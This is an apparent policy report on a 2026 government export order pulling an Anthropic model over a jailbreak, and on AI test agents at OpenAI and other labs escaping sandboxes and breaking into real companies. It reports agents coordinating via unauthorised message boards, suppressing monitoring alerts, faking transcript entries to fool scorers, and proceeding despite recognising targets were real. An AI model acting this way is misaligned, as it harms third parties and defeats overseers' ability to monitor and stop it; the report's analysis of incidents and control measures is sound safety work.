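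Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it completely. This seems likely, because officials had already asked the company to pause the release altogether, and one of them told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

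### Why the government used export law

No American statute set out a process for ordering a dangerous model off the market. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI, but it only told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites a clause saying that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security adds that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute authorising it.

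The government already had the power to control exports and could use it quickly. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the rules on what American companies may send abroad. It can use an "is informed" letter to notify a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that such letters also don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). The bureau had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

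The rules could affect people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats an American company's release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Sharing the technology with a French engineer in San Francisco can therefore count as an export to France.

It is much less clear that using a model counts as a release of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to technology alone is not a release. Commerce might reply that foreigners can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model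 on the answers. But the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. Given that exclusion, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat a release.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal basis more plausible. He suggests that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use something the rules already cover, such as software for cyberattacks. This would justify controls on those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block them. Rozenshtein points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to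 remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a company that used the models, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the suit and simply complied with the order. The episode therefore shows how fast the power works on a company that obeys. A company willing to risk the penalties could still go to court, and might win.

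### What the order left untouched

Customers use Fable 5 over the internet, so its weights never leave the servers that run it. Anthropic kept the weights throughout, and the order did not quarantine them or switch off any hardware. The company built and tested a new safeguard during the suspension, so its American staff presumably went on running the model. Its foreign staff could not run it for the first two weeks. Rozenshtein warned at the time that this could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

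This was enough to address the government's concern, which was misuse by outsiders. It would do much less about a model that was itself misbehaving. Agent-4, the misaligned model in *AI 2027*, works inside the company that built it and has no customers to cut off. An export order could bar the company's foreign staff from using it, but American staff could lawfully keep every copy running.

Export law is also weak against models that are already abroad or free to download. The developer of an open-weight model might invoke the rules' exception for widely disseminated software, and a letter to an American company cannot withdraw a Chinese model. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, quote Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, who asked how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer guardrails. The European officials in the FlowGPT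 exercise ran into the same difficulty.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the withdrawal, that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the vulnerabilities it had seen demonstrated were minor and already known. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model tested could also write the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far less capable than Fable 5.

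Anthropic had an interest in defending its own product, but some outsiders agreed with it. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. It argued that other leading models had the same issue and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories on 14 June, and *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reported nearly 150 two days later. The signatories knew the field well, but many had a professional interest in using such models, and it isn't clear how many had read Amazon's report.

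If weaker models could do the same things, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers from doing them. But the government was also worried about what else the jailbreak might unlock. An administration official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. On this view, a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than the same flaw in a weaker model's, even if it has not yet let anyone obtain anything dangerous.

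The safeguards use smaller AI systems called classifiers to check each conversation and block requests that look harmful. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, which created a wide safety margin around the dangerous ones. Anthropic says Amazon's technique got into this margin but not past it. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, though Anthropic thinks someone will probably find one for some model eventually.

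How worrying Amazon's report is therefore depends on how well a small breach predicts a large one. Neither side published an estimate, and the industry had no agreed scale for jailbreak severity. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much the technique lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two. Such a scale would have given the two sides more definite questions to argue about that Friday, but they could still have disagreed about the scores.

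Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), though attempts with the same technique are probably not independent. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also admits that the classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

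Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8 instead, which can find the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's own tests. If Anthropic is right that the jailbreak posed little danger, the classifier can't have removed much. If the government was right to fear what other jailbreaks might unlock, most of that danger remains, because the classifier blocks only one technique. The block rate is more convincing as a way for both sides to end the dispute than as a measure of how much safer the model became.

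Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view. It is in tension with the order, which came from the department CAISI belongs to, but strong safeguards can still have a worrying gap.

### The government's reasons, and an earlier quarrel

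According to Reuters, Lutnick's letter said that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. It did not describe the jailbreak. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's side the next day, in a post summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said the jailbreak broke through the guardrails separating the public model from Mythos's cyber abilities. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Amodei had refused. According to Sacks, the government then imposed the controls reluctantly and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

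Officials seem to have objected to Anthropic's attitude almost as much as to the flaw. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A senior official complained to Fox Business that the company's response had damaged trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

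At the July hearing, Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such evaluations were CAISI's job. The government has not published an evaluation of the jailbreak, and if officials first heard of it on Thursday evening, any evaluation took less than a day.

Many people suspected another motive. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company sued. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the export order showed why the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, could not tell whether the order reflected legal warfare against one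 company or extreme hawkishness about national security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Sacks denied that the order was linked to these disputes. Two later events partly support him. The government lifted the controls in under three weeks, which would be short for a punishment, and it asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of its next model, GPT-5.6. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took the OpenAI request to show that Anthropic was not the only company in trouble. But the treatment was unequal, because OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order, with a threat of prosecution, three days after its launch.

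The quarrel probably did not cause the order on its own, since Amazon's warning was real and Amazon had a stake in Anthropic's success. But the quarrel may well have made officials quicker to see a technical disagreement as defiance, and it left them with little political reason to protect the company. A government that finds a flaw in a national champion's product, as in the FlowGPT exercise, may act more slowly than the US government did here.

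### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown joined the talks with Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background, and that people close to the discussions thought this reduced friction.

On 26 June, Lutnick approved the release of Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American companies and agencies, and let Anthropic's foreign employees use it again. Fable 5 stayed blocked. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first because the government could name everyone who would have it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.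 Anthropic was still negotiating to bring Mythos 5 back to its other partners, including those abroad.

In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to tell it about malicious activity. Thomas and colleagues report that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. The known conditions cover Anthropic's behaviour but not the government's own defences, although an official had said at the start that the model must stay locked down until those defences were stronger.

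Even so, the withdrawal was fairly easy to keep in force. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few customers had probably come to depend on it, and they could fall back on Opus 4.8. The government still faced an organised protest within two days and eased the order within two weeks.

### A licence in all but name

The order affected other companies too. A person familiar with the matter told Axios the day after the withdrawal that "companies will not screw with the White House" and called the result a de facto licensing regime. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, without an order. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary scheme. The administration reportedly finished that scheme in early August but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration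 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls the scheme voluntary "in name only".

An advantage of an informal licence like this is that a developer that fears an order may hold back a risky model, so nobody has to switch it off later. But Fable 5 had been through government testing before its release, and the testers had not stopped it. More testing of the same kind might not have changed that.

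Anthropic objected that the order followed no public standard and gave no details of the threat, but it does not object to the power itself. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and for the government to be able to block those that posed unacceptable risks. Members of Congress from both parties also questioned the bureau's approach at the July hearing, and some have since turned to bills that would create a dedicated power.

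The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes requiring officials to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending a model, send it to Congress within 48 hours and let the order lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewing it. The reporting rule and the time limit would have constrained the government little here, since the whole dispute lasted 19 days. But the required finding would probably have prevented it from acting at all, because nobody had shown that the jailbreak had harmed anyone. The same rule would prevent a suspension if testers found a far more dangerous model before it had hurt anybody, which is when a shutdown would be most useful.

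The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing what they find with government testers if their disclosures can lead to enforcement. Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic, and its warning led to an order that took Anthropic's newest product offline for 19 days. The next investor to find a jailbreak may tell only the developer.

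## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

On 11 July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI controlled the systems the agents ran on and could have stopped them without a court order or a minister's approval. Its staff had seen an agent get round its restrictions about six weeks before the break-in. But when the agents' activity knocked out an internal service in early July, the company repaired it and restarted the tests.

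### From a note to a break-in

Most public information about OpenAI's side comes from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published on 26 August along with a technical report.

The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside. Many had no permission to use the internet or contact each other, but they could install software packages from a shared internal service. On 12 May, an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note in that service asking someone to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, which turned the service into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. By 26 May, agents were also using the service to get onto the internet.

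OpenAI's staff noticed trouble on four occasions.

| Date | Who noticed | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules | Their observation did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | On-call response staff | Agents scanning the research network and using the message board | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
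| 5 July | Incident responders | An outage that began on 4 July, and signs that someone had taken administrator control of the package service | Took the service offline, cancelled credentials and rebuilt it |
| 19 July | Security staff | Unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI's network | Began stopping the tests the same day |

Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, including ExploitGym, which measures hacking ability by giving each agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text called the flag. On 8 July, agents got past their isolation again and set up a new message board. METR estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the board over the next five days, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests.

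Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four of its private code repositories. Hugging Face's own security team detected and contained the attack; OpenAI did not end it. METR found that activity on the board also fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI, a customer, asked the next day whether any of its data was affected. On 19 July, the alert about credentials led OpenAI's security staff to the company's own agents. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in, and its investigation had turned up the name of one of OpenAI's systems. On 21 July,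 OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

California later sued OpenAI, and the state's lawyers describe the discovery differently. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims that it became aware of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both accounts seem partly right. OpenAI discovered on its own that agents were attacking its network, but needed Hugging Face's help to learn that they had attacked somebody else. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the same sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August.

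### Why the early alerts led to a repair

By 27 June, OpenAI had completed the first two steps between discovery and shutdown. A monitoring tool had raised an alert, and the on-call staff had traced the activity to a particular test. They also knew about the message board. OpenAI doesn't explain why the staff advised against stopping the test. They may have taken an alert about hacking as a sign that the test was working, since ExploitGym tests hacking and OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to see the full extent of what the models could do.

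On 5 July, the responders found more serious damage, but they treated it as a break-in to a piece of software. Within about two days, they completed the standard response by taking the software offline, cancelling the stolen credentials, closing the holes and telling the vendor. This was competent by ordinary security standards. But the standard response is designed for outside intruders, so it doesn't include deciding whether one of the company's own models should keep running.

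OpenAI says the leaders of this response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. But an internal team had seen the board in late May, and the on-call staff had seen it eight days earlier. Nobody seems to have argued for shutting the model down, unlike in *AI 2027*, where the safety team does so and loses. The people who might have made that argument each had only part of the evidence.

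The repair also left the model unchanged. An internal research model, which OpenAI never planned to release, carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. It was being trained while the first message board was in use. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind this model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training went on, and that training sometimes rewarded them. The repair closed the routes the responders knew about, but the agents found another within about a day of the tests restarting.

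Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks don't name anyone who can restrict a model, and this gap may have been part of the problem. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests its existing rules weren't clear enough.

OpenAI also had a better detector that it wasn't using on these tests. Its models write out their reasoning before they act, and other AI systems can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI was already monitoring many training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way. It says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

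This claim is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". But OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the incident to get better at spotting such behaviour, so a monitor designed before the incident might have caught less, even if it was otherwise as good. The warning would also have helped only if OpenAI had then stopped the tests. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping them within six hours of the alert, and at that speed a day's notice would have been ample. But the June alert came two weeks before the breach and made no difference.

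### How OpenAI stopped the agents

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. The invented timetable given earlier allowed a developer just over two hours for the whole process.

During those five and a half hours, agents read hundreds of passwords and keys in OpenAI's cloud storage and gained administrator control of a research cluster. One agent solved its assigned task properly, three minutes before the responders began shutting down the tests.

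By the end of 20 July, OpenAI had blocked anyone from starting ExploitGym and had closed most of the research environment's routes to the internet. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the research model's family and locked its weights. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. OpenAI then moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the copies from where researchers had kept them and began changing the encryption keys.

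On 29 July, ten days after the alert, OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same family that was still running with little traffic. It was the last known version on the company's own machines, and there was no sign that any agent had hidden it. Finding copies on other people's computers would presumably take longer.

OpenAI now has a stricter rule about alerts. When its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page safety, security and research staff. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI aims for the monitors to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting the behaviour, so a pause could still come an hour after detection. The company is also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

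This is close to the opposite of what happened in June. The on-call staff had found a real cause for the alert, so the new rule would have required them to pause the test if the alert was severe enough to count. Under the same rule, the runs would have been paused by 12:33 on 19 July, more than two hours before the agents began reading the stored passwords. A request for more evidence also no longer keeps the model running.

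However, the rule relies on the alerts getting through. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The ExploitGym agents had begun doing something similar. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, where an agent had made it look as though it was running one command while it ran another. These were small trials aimed at the automated scorer, but a human investigator would be reading the same transcripts.

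### The training pause and the release of GPT-6

OpenAI lost relatively little by stopping the research model, because only a small number of its own staff used it. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, also took part in the attack. They repeated one of the break-ins and copied some private data into a public dataset. OpenAI kept selling the model and said the incident had not affected the availability of any product.

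There is a reasonable case for treating the agents in the test differently from the commercial version, which is surrounded by instructions and filters that they lacked. In OpenAI's later experiments, adding the commercial setup made the models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. These experiments were preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself, but it did at least try to measure whether the model it was selling posed the same danger.

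The pause affected research more than products. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a safer way to run code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The two-week pause had ended by the time OpenAI announced it on 18 August. The largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on 26 August, while smaller runs continued.

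On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, its next major model, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety framework, and it delayed the model's release. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said Astra had not been involved in the attack on Hugging Face. But a different internal model from the same family had taken part in the attack on OpenAI's own network on 19 July. OpenAI says the two models had different later training, which shapes much of how a model behaves.

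OpenAI did not hold Astra back for long. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last unsolved problem in a famously hard mathematics benchmark. OpenAI released an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, and by 17 November the testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked it second among all models. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, had said on X that people should expect great new models soon and that the pause would affect releases further in the future. OpenAI hadn't given a release date for Astra, so it's hard for outsiders to say how long the pause delayed it.

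Axios suggested that the pause might still be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its cyberattack capabilities. Anthropic had once promised to stop training if a model became too capable for the company to control, but it weakened that promise in February. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called the pause a positive sign. She argued that what matters is whether companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than how long any particular delay lasts.

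Experts told Fortune (2026) that the investigation's computing costs were likely between $4 million and $15 million. That is probably small compared with the cost of monitoring, which continues after the pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. A rival that skips the monitoring can spend that computing power on its models, and OpenAI will presumably feel some pressure to skip it too once people stop talking about the Hugging Face break-in.

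### The response from outside

No authority appears to have ordered OpenAI to shut down a model or hand over hardware. The federal government treated OpenAI much more gently than it had treated Anthropic in June, even though OpenAI's agents had actually broken into another company. Park reports that the White House was pursuing voluntary cooperation in early August. When OpenAI delayed Astra, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

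The government had less to stop this time, because OpenAI had already ended the tests when it announced its role, and an export order would have had little effect on a research model with no customers. Officials had also been angry with Anthropic for refusing to act, and OpenAI gave them no such reason for anger. Still, nobody outside OpenAI decided whether its measures were sufficient or when it could resume training.

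The outside inquiry did not cover that either. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They used AI tools to help them read more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, apart from some cases it marks. It accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

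The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's response, its planned changes, the training runs in May, or the attack on OpenAI's own network. METR's report is therefore good evidence about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not about why people let the tests continue. The only evidence on that is OpenAI's own account, parts of which the security firm CrowdStrike checked on OpenAI's behalf. METR admits it knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

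State prosecutors were more aggressive. On 4 August, 15 Republican attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve its records. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* says they were alarmed by reports that agents had left notes telling future agents how to escape OpenAI's constraints. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California opened a formal investigation and served its own subpoena on 30 September.

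California sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the attack. The state relies on a general law against unfair business practices and on the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. It alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about how safe its testing was. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. Boone quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri added that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

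Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to end the unlawful practices and remove the nuisance, the surrender of any resulting profits, restitution, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. The penalties could be trivial. If a court counted one violation for each of the 80 or so times OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, the defendants would together owe about $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). They would owe far more if the court instead counted one violation for every customer OpenAI misled.

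The court orders might matter more. A judge could require particular safeguards for future tests, and perhaps forbid some tests until OpenAI has them. But an order would come months or years after the discovery, and OpenAI locked away the model that did most of the damage in July. The threat of liability from the suit may make companies more careful before an incident, but the suit is far too slow to stop one. Congress has considered faster powers, including a proposed AI Kill Switch Act, though *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that a July draft of the bill didn't require developers to report incidents during structured testing.

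### Warning shot, badly run test or publicity stunt

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now get around technical controls, work together without permission and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. The agents' behaviour supports this. They divided up the work, shared what they found and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to help the group. Several recognised that attacking a real company was outside their assignment and did it anyway. One agent waited until another posted "GO", which it took as authorisation.

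Other agents refused. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical", and some tried to stop others from moving private data. METR also thinks the attackers were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. They already knew how to produce the flags, but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". None of this looks like a plan to seize power, but Hugging Face still had to clean up after the attack.

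California favors the second reading, that people ran a dangerous test badly. In its complaint, the state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Much evidence supports this reading too. OpenAI had switched off safeguards, had not used its best monitoring on these tests, and had connected supposedly isolated agents to a shared service that could reach the internet. The test was also partly broken. It had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that never give up will tend to look for another way when they can't solve a task honestly.

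If bad configuration were the whole explanation, the repair in early July should have worked better. OpenAI closed the known holes, and agents found new ones almost at once. The repair could be called half-hearted, because the rebuilt service still had a route to the internet. In a test like ExploitGym, a machine with no outside connection might have contained the agents. But isolation is less useful for agents whose ordinary work requires the internet, which are the ones companies most want to sell.

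Willison (2026) suspects that training was the main cause, because a model rewarded for results will learn whatever gets them. This fits OpenAI's finding that rule-breaking rose during training. It also makes the first two readings less opposed than they sound. People at OpenAI made mistakes in setting up the training, the test and the monitoring, and as a result the model attacked another company without anyone telling it to.

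Some people suspect a publicity stunt, since a story about an unstoppable AI hacker advertises the product. They can point to OpenAI's first public statement (OpenAI, 2026), which stressed the models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to them. The pause could also have been an excuse for delays that OpenAI expected anyway, though there is little public evidence to settle that.

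The attack was real, because Hugging Face found and reported it before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. If OpenAI had staged it, the company would also probably not have included the ignored alert from June, which has since given prosecutors useful material. California says OpenAI has admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while disclosing only 27 such incidents publicly. Some of the 80 may have been minor, since broad definitions of loss of control include brief lapses. But if OpenAI had wanted to frighten people into buying its models, it would have had little reason to keep quiet about the other 50 or so.

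## Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta that entered real systems during tests

OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which gave other developers a reason to check their own tests. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also reported a case. Several of those that reported cases stopped tests, but none appears to have withdrawn a model from its users.

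### Who noticed, and how late

Anthropic began reading old test transcripts on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, after finding signs that Claude models might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three break-ins, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in the company's files for about three months. The first two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

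The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a fourth break-in, from January. They then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

An outside firm called Irregular built the tests in all four cases, as well as those that led to the incidents at Google and Meta. *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (Senjo M R, 2026) reports that Irregular told Google in late July about intrusions into three companies in May. Google did not disclose them until the *Wall Street Journal* asked in September. It said disclosure had not been warranted because Gemini did no damage and stopped each time it identified a company as real. Google compared the process to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find its flaws, though companies that run bounties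 invite people to look.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company, which Meta did not name. Huo (2026) called Meta's statement brief and vague in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

AISI noticed much sooner. Its security staff got an alert on 28 July about activity that had begun three days earlier, and they ended every run within an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent had tried to get malicious code into a public software project and had invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

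| Case | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | Who heard about it | What happened to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | Irregular and the victims from 27 July; the public on 30 July | Tests stopped, but no known withdrawal |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic, August | The victim; the public on 9 September | No known restriction |
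| AISI | 25–28 July | AISI's security staff, 28 July | GitHub, which hosted the project, and other affected parties; the public on 4 August | AISI ended the runs and cut its own staff's access to the most capable models |
| Google | May | Irregular, which told Google in late July | The public on 18 September | No known restriction |
| Meta | Not disclosed at first | Not disclosed at first | The public on 5 August | No known restriction |

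### A bad test or a bad model

In its tests, Anthropic asked each model to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. It told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In July, Anthropic therefore judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment.

Anthropic changed its mind on 9 September. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes two faults in the models themselves. One is biased reasoning, in which a model explains away signs that the systems it is attacking are real. The other is recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when this could hurt somebody.

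Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It published a malicious package in a public software repository, and fifteen outside systems installed the package before the repository removed it. The model then entered a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it mostly described its surroundings as a simulation. But when researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion at about 1% of its steps.

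The researchers also restarted Mythos 5 from just before it committed to its plan, with the evidence altered. When there were stronger signs that the target was real, the model mentioned that possibility in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It reliably abandoned the original plan only when it received an explicit message that the target was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

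Much of Anthropic's account supports the case for fixing the test. A properly sealed test would have prevented all four incidents, and Anthropic had not told the models which systems were off limits. When researchers added a reminder of the limits, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up on a task that had become impossible, but the command for giving up did not work. Lawyers at the firm Lowenstein also point out that the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents all happened outside ordinary commercial use. They warn that treating different failures as one would lead to the wrong remedy.

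People who want to stop the model can cite many of the same facts. The reminder worked in only 40% of replays once Mythos 5 had taken three more steps. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on in all four of its runs. It said yes 75% of the time when researchers asked whether it had permission, but always admitted that it had none when they asked who had given permission.

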